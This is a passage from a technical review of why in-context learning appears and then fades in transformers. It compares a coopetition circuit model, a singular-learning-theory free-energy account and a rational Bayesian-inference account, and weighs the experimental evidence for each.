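Suppose each strategy's error is 1 when the network has learned nothing. The total loss is then (1 + 0.1) × 1 = 1.1. Learning ICL alone reduces it to 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and replacing ICL with CIWL reduces it to zero. ICL therefore removes 91% of the loss, but only CIWL can remove the rest.

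The simulated run starts on a plateau, where all the products are small. CIWL develops slowly and helps train $b$ and $c$. ICL uses the same two vectors and otherwise needs only the short vector $a$, so its error drops first and is close to its minimum after about 5,000 iterations. The vector $d$ keeps growing because a loss of 0.1 remains. As it grows, it pushes $a$ back to zero, and ICL disappears.

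A simplified calculation shows why the two strategies don't settle on a compromise. Fix $b$ and $c$ at their targets, and let $a$ and $d$ be fractions $r$ and $s$ of theirs. The loss becomes

$$\big((1-r)^2+0.1\big)(1-s)^2 + 0.1\,r^2s^2.$$

When ICL is complete ($r = 1$), the best value of $s$ is 0.5. But at $s = 0.5$, the best $r$ is only 0.91. This raises the best $s$ to 0.57, which lowers the best $r$ to 0.85. The cycle continues until $r$ is 0 and $s$ is 1.

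In this model, ICL is transient only if both $\alpha$ and $\mu_1$ are nonzero. If $\alpha$ were zero, nothing would push $a$ down, and the network could keep both strategies. If $\mu_1$ were zero, complete ICL would leave no loss for CIWL to remove. In simulations with $\mu_1 = 0$, ICL appeared first and stayed, while $d$ shrank to zero.

### How well the model matches the transformer

The model matches the transformer only qualitatively. Singh and colleagues chose the constants and vector lengths by hand instead of measuring them in the transformer, and they didn't convert the model's iterations into training sequences. Across 12 random seeds, the order of events was largely the same but the timing varied, and some runs never left the initial plateau.

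In the simulation, the CIWL error unexpectedly rises slightly when ICL is almost complete, then falls again. This led them to find a similar bump in the transformer's loss on the CIWL test. They don't fully understand the bump but suspect that the competition briefly sets CIWL back. The equations make this plausible, because the factor $L_{\text{ICL}}+\mu_1$ that drives $d$ falls from 1.1 to 0.1 while the penalty from $a$ grows.

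The evidence for cooperation comes from training on data that only ICL can solve, because the labels change from sequence to sequence. The transformer got stuck at a loss of log 2, which Singh and colleagues attribute to random guessing between the two context labels. When they gave it the second layer from a completed ordinary training run and kept that layer fixed, ICL emerged quickly. The model explains why the supplied layer helps, but it may understate how much ICL needs it. When both strategies are equally weak, CIWL only about doubles the pull on $b$ and $c$, which seems too little to explain why the transformer had so much trouble learning ICL without it.

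That second layer had once served ICL, so it might have kept traces of it. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues took second layers from a network trained only on CIWL data. Layers saved after roughly 10 to 32 million sequences enabled ICL, while earlier and later ones did not. The early failures fit the model, because $b$ and $c$ need time to develop, but the late failures contradict it. In the model, both strategies have the same targets for $b$ and $c$, so more training on CIWL should never make the shared parts less useful for ICL. In the real network, the second layer apparently becomes too specialized.

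Another experiment tests whether ICL also helps CIWL. When Singh and colleagues prevented ICL by stopping first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, CIWL developed at nearly the same pace. In the model, ICL speeds up CIWL by training the shared vectors but slows it down by removing most of the loss. These effects would have to roughly cancel to match the experiment, and the published simulations don't show whether they do.

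The strongest test of the model is the exact-copy experiment. Putting an identical drawing of the query in the context removes the matching error, which corresponds to $\mu_1 = 0$, and ICL persisted as predicted. The 12-layer result is weaker evidence than the two-layer result, because ICL had not fully faded in the 12-layer comparison run either. The test supports the role of $\mu_1$ but gives little evidence about whether the two strategies share parts, because a model with separate parts and the same leftover error could make the same prediction.

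Rescaling $a$, $b$ and $d$ can also shrink the competition term while both strategies still work perfectly. If $b$ doubles while $a$ and $d$ are half their target values, the penalty is only a sixteenth as large. The total loss is then about 0.006, compared with 0.1 for ICL alone, and further rescaling brings it arbitrarily close to zero. The disappearance of ICL in the simulations therefore depends on the path gradient descent takes as well as on which strategy has the lower error.

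The model does not explain some of the transformer's behaviour. With MLPs and only five drawings per class, ICL faded and later returned, but nothing in the model would make it return once CIWL is complete. Without MLPs, ICL emerged only when the network learned its own positional encodings, and not with either of two standard alternatives.

### What survives of the independent race

The basic form of competition survives. In both theories, a strategy learns more slowly when the other already explains much of the loss. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, prove a version of this for a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Once in-weights learning is in place, the average gradient for the induction head shrinks to approximately a fraction

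$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$$

of its original size. Here $f_r$ is the share of queries that are too rare to memorize, and $f_v$ is the share of common queries whose answer differs from the stored one. If these are 10% and 5%, the fraction is 0.145, so the induction head learns about seven times more slowly. In-weights learning in this network takes a direct route from the query to the output and doesn't use the induction head's parts. Two layers of attention therefore don't force the strategies to share.

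The results of Singh and colleagues are also consistent with the idea that a fast enough in-weights strategy can prevent ICL. When they took a network in which CIWL had fully formed and trained it further on ordinary data, ICL never appeared. In the model, $L_{\text{CIWL}}$ is zero once CIWL has fully formed, so nothing drives $a$ to grow.

Gibson and colleagues found that learning speeds determine when Markov-chain networks first switch to generalization. Two of the circuits in these networks share a first layer, but the memorizing circuit that competes at this switch is a simpler one that doesn't use the shared first-layer operation. The result therefore doesn't show that the race theory holds for strategies that share parts.

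When the two strategies share parts, a partly formed in-weights strategy can speed up ICL. This contradicts Nguyen and Reddy's theory, in which memorization can delay or prevent ICL but never help it. It also undermines their method of measuring each strategy's learning time separately and comparing the two. In Singh and colleagues' task, ICL appears early in ordinary training, but it develops so slowly on its own that such a comparison could easily predict it would never appear.

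Predictions based on a strategy's own starting weights also become unreliable. Musat and colleagues trained three-layer transformers in which any two layers could form an induction head, giving three possible circuits. Which circuit won depended partly on the initial strength of components it didn't use. The starting conditions that favoured the two circuits sharing a first-layer component had no sharp boundary between them, but both sets were sharply separated from those that favoured the third circuit, which used the same layers differently. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, by contrast, the time ICL needs without memorization depends only on the attention head's own starting values.

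The end state also changes. Nguyen and Reddy's formula linking the losses on the ICL and IWL tests assumes that, late in training, the network can recall labels without the context. A CIWL network fails the IWL test even after ICL has disappeared, so the formula doesn't apply to it. Nguyen and Reddy's explanation of transience also requires a penalty on the attention head, whereas the coopetition model needs only a leftover error and a conflict over the first layer. The coopetition model is therefore a better candidate for explaining the original transience experiment, although it assumes the conflict instead of deriving it from the attention mechanism.

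None of this refutes the race theory for the network that Nguyen and Reddy studied. In that network, a single attention layer can copy labels while a separate MLP stores them, and the measured growth of the task-diversity threshold with context length still supports the theory. The theory is less reliable when both strategies must use the same attention heads.

ICL can also develop without help from the other strategy. In 2025, Muşat and colleagues found that an induction head formed slightly faster on a simpler task when they removed all the parameters it didn't need. Singh and colleagues' 2024 experiments, most of which used 50 classes and five labels, also produced ICL on data that only ICL could solve. More classes made matching slower to learn, and more labels made copying slower. A partly trained second layer may have helped so much in the other 2025 task because that task had 12,800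 classes and 12,800 labels.

Some evidence suggests that larger models also reuse parts. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 language models and found that many heads that encode the task in the prompt started out as induction heads. They speculate that induction makes the later mechanism easier to learn. But both mechanisms are forms of ICL, so the finding doesn't show that ICL and stored associations share parts in those models.

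## Loss against complexity in weight space: singular learning theory

The race and coopetition models describe how particular circuits grow. A more general explanation of transience uses only each solution's loss and complexity. Carroll and colleagues apply it to linear regression, where the memorizing predictor has the lower loss on the training tasks but networks often learn the general solution, ridge regression, first. They trained without weight decay, so a penalty on the weights can't explain why ridge regression later disappears in their networks.

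The explanation comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many weight settings compute the same function. In the theory, a simple solution with a higher loss is more probable when data are scarce, and a complex solution with a lower loss overtakes it as data accumulate. Carroll and colleagues propose that gradient training follows a similar pattern.

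### The probability of a solution

Bayesian statistics treats the weights as unknown and gives every possible setting a probability. Before any data arrive, a prior distribution $\varphi(w)$ spreads the probability over all settings. After $n$ training samples, the probability of a setting $w$ is proportional to

$$\varphi(w)\,e^{-n\ell_n(w)},$$

where $\ell_n(w)$ is the average loss on those samples. The loss here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the observed output. This updated distribution is the posterior. Small differences in loss add up quickly. If one setting's average loss is 0.01 lower than another's, its relative probability grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, over 1,000 samples.

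A solution such as ridge regression corresponds to a whole region of weight settings. Its probability therefore depends on how many good settings the region contains as well as on how well the best one fits. For a region $U$, the total is proportional to

$$Z_n(U) = \int_U \varphi(w)\,e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\,dw,$$

and the free energy of the region is $F_n(U) = -\log Z_n(U)$. The region with the lower free energy is the more probable one.

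### Flat and curved minima

The number of good settings depends on the shape of the loss around its minimum. If a network has a single weight $w$ and its loss is $w^2$, the settings with a loss below $\epsilon$ lie between $-\sqrt\epsilon$ and $\sqrt\epsilon$. Lowering $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the width of this interval from 0.2 to 0.02. If the loss is $w^4$, the minimum is flatter, and the same change reduces the width only from 0.63 to 0.2.

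The widths shrink as $\epsilon^{1/2}$ for the curved minimum and $\epsilon^{1/4}$ for the flat one. The exponent is the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduces as a measure of a solution's complexity. The flat minimum has the smaller $\lambda$, so it counts as simpler. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. In an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with $d$ weights, each weight adds 1/2, so $\lambda$ is $d/2$. Neural networks have a $\lambda$ smaller than $d/2$ because many changes to their weights barely affect the output.

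Lau and colleagues also interpret $\lambda$ in terms of information. Once the error is small, halving it requires specifying the weights with about $\lambda$ more bits. (This differs from the compressed code length that Wurgaft and colleagues use to measure complexity.)

The free energy follows from the same exponent. Only settings whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the region's minimum contribute much to $Z_n$, because the exponential suppresses the rest. Their volume is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, so $Z_n$ is roughly $e^{-n\ell}\,n^{-\lambda}$, where $\ell$ is the minimum loss. Taking minus the logarithm gives

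$$F_n \approx n\ell + \lambda\log n.$$

Watanabe proved a precise version of this formula for singular models, with remaining terms that grow no faster than $\log\log n$.

### When the complex solution takes over

Suppose the memorizing region has the lower loss and the generalizing region has the lower complexity. The memorizing region becomes the more probable one when

$$n\,(\ell_{\text{gen}} - \ell_{\text{mem}}) > (\lambda_{\text{mem}} - \lambda_{\text{gen}})\log n.$$

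The left side grows in proportion to $n$ and the right side in proportion to $\log n$, so any loss gap eventually outweighs the complexity gap.

With a loss gap of 0.01 and a complexity gap of 50, the switch to memorizing comes when $n/\log n$ reaches 5,000, at about 54,500 samples. At 10,000 samples, memorizing's lower loss lowers its free energy by only 100 units, while its higher complexity adds 460. The switch is abrupt. The two regions are equally probable at 54,500 samples, and 1,000 samples later the memorizing region is about 9,000 times as probable.

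Increasing task diversity K shrinks the loss gap because the memorizing predictor approaches ridge. It should also widen the complexity gap, since the memorizing solution has to store more tasks while the ridge solution stays the same. If the loss gap halves and the complexity gap doubles, the switch moves from 54,500 to about 248,000 samples. If the loss gap falls to a tenth of its original size and the complexity gap quadruples, the switch moves to about 3 million. At a large enough K, the switch would come after any practical training run ends.

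Carroll and colleagues derive three predictions from this. With very few tasks, memorizing should be more accurate and simpler than ridge, so the network should learn to memorize directly. With an intermediate number, the network should first approach ridge and then switch to memorizing, and the switch should come later as K grows. With many tasks, it should reach ridge and stay there until training ends.

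### Ridge regression that comes and goes

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, had already described this sequence and called it "forgetting". They trained 8-layer transformers on the regression task of Raventós and colleagues, with pools of 2 to about a million tasks. With 2 to 8 tasks, the networks never generalized. With 16 to 64, the error on new tasks fell partway to the level of ridge regression and then rose. With 128 to 2,048, it reached that level before rising, and the networks ended up between ridge regression and the memorizing predictor. With 4,096 or more, they continued to match ridge regression.

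Forgetting occurred across model sizes, learning rates and learning-rate schedules. With pools of 256 to 2,048 tasks, larger models forgot more. Panwar and colleagues suggested that a network learns the normal distribution first because it is simpler than a long list of particular tasks, though more complex than a very short one. This explains only why the network learns ridge regression first.

Carroll and colleagues studied the phenomenon in two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters. The tasks were 8-dimensional, with 16 examples per sequence and a noise variance of 0.125. K ranged from 1 to $2^{15}$, and another network received a new task for every sequence. Each run lasted 150,000 steps, with 1,024 new sequences per step. All networks started from the same weights. Each pool contained all the tasks in the smaller pools, so one task was common to every network.

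They used this common task to compare how the networks developed. At more than 2,000 points in training, they recorded each network's predictions on the same 512 sequences as a list of 8,192 numbers. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the combined lists from all the networks. This let them represent each network's training as a path, with a few of those directions as axes.

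Progress along the first direction mostly reflected falling loss on the common task. The second direction corresponded to the difference between ridge and the memorizing predictor, although the analysis included neither predictor. With few tasks, the paths led straight to the memorizing predictor. With more tasks, they bent further towards ridge before reaching the memorizing predictor. With 362 or more tasks, they led to ridge and stayed there.

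The first two directions account for only 27.5% of the variation, and principal component analysis can produce similar curves even from random motion. Carroll and colleagues relied on the bends only because they coincided with changes in the error on new tasks. The table shows when this error was lowest, which is when a network starts to move away from ridge, if it does.

| Tasks (K) | Step with the lowest error on new tasks | Behaviour at the end of training |
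|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | memorizing |
| 32 | 3,180 | memorizing |
| 64 | 9,200 | memorizing |
| 128 | 14,700 | memorizing |
| 256 | 29,700 | between the two |
| 512 | 34,400 | ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | ridge |

As predicted, networks left ridge later when K was larger, but the time they took increased unevenly. Doubling the pool from 16 to 32 tasks increased it by about a quarter, while doubling the pool again to 64 nearly tripled it. Steps are also an uneven measure of training here, because the learning rate rose steadily during the first 50,000 steps, and every network that left ridge began to do so in that period.

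### Measuring the complexity of a trained network

To check the explanation, Carroll and colleagues needed the loss and complexity of both solutions. The loss was easy to measure. The gap in loss between the two ideal predictors shrank as K grew, and the trained networks had losses close to those of the predictors they resembled.

For complexity, they used an estimator that Lau and colleagues had developed. It starts at the trained weights $w^*$ and takes many small random steps that favour low loss, while a weak pull keeps the weights near $w^*$. The estimate is

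$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss of the sampled weights} - \text{loss at } w^*\big),$$

where $n\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. In a flat basin the loss rises little and the estimate is low. For the one-weight examples, without the pull, the average loss of the samples is $1/(2n\beta)$ when the loss is $w^2$ and $1/(4n\beta)$ when it is $w^4$, so the formula returns the correct values of 1/2 and 1/4.

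Carroll and colleagues ran eight sampling chains of 4,000 steps for each network and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each. They measured the complexity of ridge in networks fully trained on many tasks, whose estimates converged to a common level. In networks that had learned to memorize, the estimated complexity increased with K. It was below the ridge level for the smallest pools and rose above it at about the K where transience began. This crossing is the best evidence for the account, because the theory predicts no transient ridge phase when memorizing is both simpler and more accurate.

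However, the estimated complexity of memorizing networks levelled off above 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that these networks may only have approximated the memorizing predictor. If the estimates are right, a growing complexity gap can't explain why networks departed from ridge more than four times later with 128 tasks than with 32, and the shrinking loss gap would have to explain the whole delay. For the largest pools, no network learned to memorize, so Carroll and colleagues could not measure the complexity of a memorizing solution.

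They also estimated complexity throughout training. For some of the smaller pools with a transient ridge phase, the estimate rose sharply around the time the network began to leave ridge, as the theory suggests. For larger pools, the rise was weak or absent. A decline in the estimates for all networks at about that time may have hidden the rise.

### How far to trust the estimates

Lau and colleagues found the estimator accurate in networks of purely linear layers with up to 100 million parameters, where the true values are known. For most other networks the true values are unknown, so they recommend comparing estimates between similar models instead of interpreting individual numbers. These comparisons can also be biased. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark of sampling methods, reports that all of the methods behaved differently at special weight settings than at generic ones, even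 in linear networks. If the two regression solutions differ in a similar way, part of the measured gap between them could come from the sampler.

The estimates also depend on the sampler's settings. In theory, $n\beta$ should equal $n/\log n$, but *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that researchers often use other values because the sampler then behaves better. Carroll and colleagues used 30, the highest value that gave stable results. That is the theoretical value for about 150 sequences, but their networks trained on 154 million. Their estimates therefore describe the basins at a much coarser scale than the theory does.

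*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) also criticizes the method's pull towards the trained weights as ad hoc, and its need for long sampling runs. In most of the 25 cases that Carroll and colleagues checked, the average loss changed by less than 1% between the early and late parts of sampling, but the chains for the final networks with few tasks had not settled. Those networks memorize, so the less reliable estimates are on the memorizing side of the comparison. The crossing also appeared in three smaller architectures, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one network.

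### Why some networks never leave ridge

The theory predicts that the memorizing solution will eventually be preferred to ridge for every finite K, provided the network can represent it accurately enough. Yet networks trained on 362 or more tasks stayed at the ridge solution. Carroll and colleagues consider several reasons without settling on one.

Two results are evidence against the explanation that training was too short. Networks near the threshold were closest to ridge after 25,000 to 30,000 steps, which left most of the run for a switch. Raventós and colleagues found that with more than $2^{10}$ tasks, their small model was still approaching ridge after two million steps, although the trend from smaller pools predicted that it would turn away from ridge earlier.

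The network might also be unable to represent a sufficiently accurate memorizing predictor. The threshold was slightly lower in the smaller architectures, which suggests capacity plays some role. A network with 2.65 million weights should easily store the vectors for 256 tasks, which total only 2,048 numbers. Comparing all of them with the context and computing the weighted average could be harder.

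Alternatively, the network may lose its ability to change. The general decline in estimated complexity resembles a stage in earlier experiments when many internal weights collapsed to zero, which could make it hard to build a new solution. Or gradient training may not follow the Bayesian rule at this point.

### Gradient training is not Bayesian sampling

This last possibility is part of a more general objection, that the posterior takes every weight setting into account, however far apart they are, while gradient descent follows a single path and can only reach a better region if the path leads there. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says there is little reason in advance to expect methods like gradient descent to favour the solutions that singular learning theory favours.

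Carroll and colleagues accept that the theory describes Bayesian inference, not gradient training. They attribute transience to an unknown principle of "dynamic internal model selection", in which loss and complexity are main factors. They argue that flat directions around a minimum are known to influence the paths of many systems that move downhill, so they probably influence training too.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a small network that compresses six inputs into two dimensions. One of its main solutions arranges the inputs as a pentagon, and another as a hexagon. The hexagon has a lower loss (0.048 compared with 0.069) but a higher $\lambda$ (8.5 compared with 7). The free energy formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 training samples, and sampling from the posterior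 showed the switch between 600 and 700.

In gradient training, the network also moved from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss, but Chen and colleagues never saw it switch from the pentagon to the hexagon. They point out that two regions can be far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss, so a switch in the posterior need not occur in training. They propose a weaker hypothesis, that every transition in training has a counterpart in the posterior. This hypothesis can't explain the threshold, because it is consistent both with a network that moves from ridge to memorizing and with one that never leaves ridge.

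Later work has strengthened the connection for networks that have trained for a long time. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) notes that a standard method of sampling from the posterior has the same form as plain gradient descent, except for the source of the random noise. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue that the long-run distribution of weights under stochastic gradient descent is a posterior modified by how easily training can reach each region. They trained many small networks on a simple two-dimensional classification task and compared the solutions with samples from the posterior. They then corrected for accessibility, choosing one parameter of the correction to improve the fit, and the two distributions almost matched.

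This result doesn't extend easily to transient ridge. Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume that the distribution has settled, but a transient solution exists only before then. Their theory also doesn't fully cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which Carroll and colleagues used.

Another difficulty is that elapsed time differs from growth in $n$, which shifts the posterior's balance towards complex solutions. In the long-run distribution of gradient descent, the balance depends on the noise in the updates, which elapsed time alone doesn't reduce. Carroll and colleagues were raising the learning rate when their networks left ridge. Lau and colleagues had found that higher learning rates led an image classifier to solutions with lower estimated complexity, so the rising rate should, if anything, have favoured ridge.

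Recent papers tend to make more limited claims. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says the theory has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its connection to gradient training is still a conjecture. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) uses $\lambda$ to determine which of two solutions should be favoured. It explicitly does not equate the number of samples with training time, and treats when the switch happens as a separate question about the optimizer.

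Carroll and colleagues likewise predict the order of the solutions and the effect of K without fitting a switching time. A rough calculation shows that setting $n$ to the number of training sequences seen wouldn't work. With 128 tasks, the memorizing predictor can nearly always identify the task from four examples, while ridge still lacks information about four of the eight dimensions. Ridge's expected squared error on the next prediction is therefore about 4 higher, which adds about 16 to the loss of each sequence at a noise variance of 0.125.

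The complexity gap is at most half the number of weights, or about 1.3 million. Even with a gap that large, the formula predicts a switch after at most 1.2 million sequences. But after 15 million, the network was still as close to ridge as it ever got. Unless the terms the formula leaves out are very large, the network stayed with the simple solution at least twelve times longer than the posterior would have.

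## Strategy choice as rational inference

The free-energy formula predicts a much earlier switch to memorizing than Carroll and colleagues observed. Wurgaft and colleagues also explain the switch by a tradeoff between loss and complexity, but they build a delay into the theory by assuming that a network learns less from each new sequence than an ideal reasoner would and starts with a bias toward simple strategies. The resulting formula has three adjustable numbers and reproduces the outputs of small transformers through most of their training without any information about their weights.

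### Optimal behaviour under constraints

The psychologist John Anderson introduced the method in cognitive science as rational analysis. It explains behaviour as the best response to an environment, given the learner's goal and limitations. For instance, a rational analysis of forgetting might show that people mostly forget what they are unlikely to need again. For a transformer, the environment is the training data, the goal is a low loss, and the limitations are slow learning and a bias towards simple solutions.

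Raventós and colleagues described ICL above their threshold as non-Bayesian, because the memorizing predictor is optimal for a finite pool of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether this behavior is Bayesian depends on the prior. If the prior assigns more probability to simple predictors, a reasoner who hasn't seen much data should prefer the generalizing predictor, even though its training loss is higher.

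This reply is risky because a suitable starting preference can make almost any behaviour look optimal. The assumptions therefore need support from outside the data they are meant to explain. There is plenty of evidence that loss falls as a power law and that networks favour simple functions, but much less for the exact form of simplicity bias assumed here.

### Inference within a sequence and across training

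The account is hierarchical because inference happens at two levels. Within a sequence, the memorizing and generalizing predictors each work out which task probably produced the context. Across training, the network works out which of the two predictors the training data support. Its output is an average of their predictions, weighted by the probability of each:

$$h(s_i \mid s_{<i}) = p_M\, M(s_i \mid s_{<i}) + (1-p_M)\, G(s_i \mid s_{<i}).$$

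Here $M$ is the memorizing predictor, $G$ is the generalizing one, and $p_M$ is the probability of $M$ after training. It depends on task diversity $K$ and the amount of training $n$, and is the same for every sequence.

In the earlier regression example with two stored slopes, the memorizing predictor estimated a slope of 0.92 and ridge estimated 0.32. A network would estimate 0.39 at $p_M = 0.12$, 0.62 at $p_M = 0.5$, and 0.85 at $p_M = 0.88$.

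### Deriving the odds of memorizing

By Bayes' rule, the odds of memorizing equal the prior odds times how much more probable the memorizing predictor makes the training data. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum.

A predictor with average loss $L$ assigns $n$ sequences a log probability of $-nL$. For an ideal reasoner, the data term, which measures the evidence for memorizing over generalizing, is therefore $n\,\Delta L$, where $\Delta L$ is the generalizing predictor's average loss minus the memorizing predictor's.

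A network uses its data less efficiently, so Wurgaft and colleagues replace $n$ with a smaller effective number of samples. They assume that the training loss approaches its final value as a power law, with $A/n^{\alpha}$ still to go after $n$ samples. Adding this up over training and dividing by the loss of a predictor gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{A}{i^{\alpha}} \approx \gamma\, n^{1-\alpha},$$

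where $\gamma$ collects the constants. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a hundred times as much training gives only ten times as much evidence.

This step is less rigorous than the rest. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the sum as the loss that training has removed, but it adds up the loss that remains at each step. The loss removed would level off instead of growing as $n^{1-\alpha}$. They also treat $\gamma$ as the same for both predictors and for every K, although it contains the loss $L$, which differs between them. The power law is best seen as a plausible guess about how evidence accumulates, and its justification has to come from the fits.

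The other term comes from the simplicity bias. The Kolmogorov complexity $C$ of a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A standard result in algorithmic information theory links a program of length $C$ to a probability of about $2^{-C}$. Wurgaft and colleagues use $2^{-C^{\beta}}$ instead, adding the power $\beta$ because a transformer isn't a general-purpose computer.

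Together, these assumptions give the log odds of memorizing:

$$\eta = \gamma\, n^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta C, \qquad \Delta C = \ln 2\,\big(C_M^{\beta} - C_G^{\beta}\big).$$

The probability of memorizing is then $p_M = 1/(1+e^{-\eta})$. Early in training, $\eta$ is negative if the memorizing predictor is more complex, so the network generalizes. The evidence term grows with $n$ while the complexity term stays the same, so the network eventually starts memorizing.

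### Complexity as the size of a compressed file

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimate it by compression. They bundle each predictor's Python code with any data it needs, such as the table of urn probabilities for the memorizing predictor. They then remove comments and unneeded whitespace, compress the bundle with four standard programs, and use the smallest result as the estimate. The generalizing predictor's bundle stays the same size regardless of the task pool, while the memorizing predictor's grows with each task it stores.

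Using these sizes directly would make the bias towards simplicity far too strong. Suppose the code takes 4,000 bits and the stored tasks take another 64,000. With $\beta = 1$, the complexity gap is about 44,000, so memorizing starts with odds of one to $e^{44{,}000}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the gap is only 137. A smaller $\beta$ also makes the gap less sensitive to the number of tasks. With $\beta = 0.5$, storing four times as many tasks multiplies the gap by 2.3 instead of 4.

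The other two fitted numbers control how much the evidence counts. A larger $\gamma$ makes all the evidence count for more, while a larger $\alpha$ makes later samples add less than earlier ones. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed any one of the three numbers, the formula fitted worse. Without $\alpha$, for example, it predicted that networks would memorize much faster than they did.

### When the network switches

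The network is halfway between the two predictors when $\eta = 0$. Solving for $n$ gives the switching time:

$$n^* = \left[\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$, a loss gap of 0.1 and a complexity gap of 10, the ratio in brackets is 100 and the exponent is 2, so the switch comes after 10,000 samples. Doubling the complexity gap quadruples the switching time to 40,000 samples. Halving the loss gap as well quadruples it again, to 160,000.

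The change is fairly quick once it begins. In the original example, the probability of memorizing is below 0.01% at the start, 16% after 7,000 samples and 86% after 14,000.

As in the free-energy account, larger pools widen the complexity gap and narrow the loss gap, which delays the switch, possibly beyond any realistic training run. The exponent is greater than 1, so it amplifies both effects, and the switching time can grow faster than K. For example, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 and the stored tasks make up most of the complexity, the complexity gap alone makes the time grow in proportion to K, and the shrinking loss gap makes it grow faster. With a much smaller $\beta$, the time could grow more slowly than K.

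In the free-energy account, the complexity penalty grows with $\log n$, because more data require specifying the weights more precisely. Here the penalty is fixed, because the compressed file stores each number at a set precision.

The difference in how evidence accumulates matters much more. In the free-energy example, the switch came at 54,500 samples, where the complexity cost was about 545. Halving the loss gap moves the switch to about 117,000 samples. If the cost were fixed at 545 and evidence still grew in proportion to $n$, the switch would move to 109,000, nearly the same. With the cost still fixed but $\alpha = 0.5$, it would move to 218,000.

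The two accounts also measure complexity on different objects. Carroll and colleagues could estimate it only for solutions that a network had learned, whereas a pool of any size can be compressed into a file. But the file's size doesn't directly measure how hard it is for a transformer to learn a predictor.

### Fits to urns, regression and classification

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on all three families of tasks. Their transformers had an internal width of 64 and one attention head per layer, and most trained for 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate. In each setting, they trained 11 networks with pools of 4 to 4,096 tasks and mapped how behaviour varied with training time and task diversity. They produced 72 maps by varying the context length, the dimension of the tasks and the width of the MLP.

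They fitted the three numbers separately for each map by comparing the formula's predictions with the network's outputs on 80% of the map's combinations of training time and K, keeping the rest for checking. They then compared $p_M$ with the network's measured position between the predictors, a measurement they hadn't used in the fit.

| Tasks | Mean agreement with next-token predictions | Correlation of $p_M$ with measured position |
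|---|---|---|
| Urns | 0.97 (Spearman rank correlation) | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | 0.97 ($R^2$, the share of variance explained) | 0.99 |
| Classification | 0.92 (rate of agreement) | 0.98 |

Matching next-token predictions is a weak test when K is large, because the two predictors then give similar answers and almost any average of them would fit. The correlations with position are more informative, but most of each map consists of two large regions where the network is close to one predictor or the other. A formula that puts the boundary in the right place will therefore score well even if it is wrong about the transition.

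Still, three fitted values per map is a small number. Park and colleagues had earlier described networks as mixtures of predictors, but they fitted the mixing weights separately at every combination of training time and K. For many of the maps here, that method would take more than 900 fitted values, and it couldn't predict results for a combination left out of the fit.

The formula doesn't apply at the start of training. Since $\eta$ is negative there, the formula would imply that an untrained network generalizes well. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply it only once some mixture of the two predictors describes the network reasonably well, using a cutoff chosen by judgment. Their account doesn't cover how a network first acquires either strategy, including the sudden onset of ICL.

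### Three predictions about the switch

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested predictions of the formula, mainly on urns. One was that a network's position, plotted against $n^{1-\alpha}$, follows an S-shaped curve. It did, even for large pools, where the network moved only slowly towards memorizing. But the curves often levelled off before reaching the memorizing predictor, whereas in the theory they always reach that predictor if it has the lower loss.

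The theory also predicts that behaviour should change quickly near the boundary where the predictors are equally probable. The measured curves did bend most sharply near that boundary, but the bending was calculated from fitted S-curves, not from the raw measurements, so this result partly follows from the chosen shape.

The boldest prediction is that the switching time grows faster than K. Testing it required runs of 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. Wurgaft and colleagues also lowered the learning rate during training, because this had brought networks closer to the predicted curves. The switching times followed the prediction except for the last two, which came later.

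They compare the effect of the learning rate to slow cooling, which helps a random search settle in the best solution instead of getting stuck. But the effect was unreliable. In regression, lowering the rate helped after a warm-up of 500 steps but not after one of 5,000. In the urn task, networks that at first followed the predicted curve could level off later.

Earlier regression experiments also make the faster-than-K trend less certain. In Raventós and colleagues' small model, the time before networks began to depart from ridge grew only as about $K^{0.47}$. In Carroll and colleagues' runs, it grew roughly twelvefold when the pool grew sixteenfold. Both studies measured when the departure began, not its halfway point, and both changed the learning rate during training. Their results therefore don't refute the prediction for urns, but they suggest that the trend may not hold for every task.

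### Does diverse training drift back to memorizing?

Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the threshold, more training brings a network closer to ridge regression, and they saw no later turn towards memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues call this claim false. They argue that the earlier work looked only at the distance to ridge, when it should have compared the distances to both predictors. Their relative distance for a network $h$ is

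$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{d(h,G) - d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right),$$

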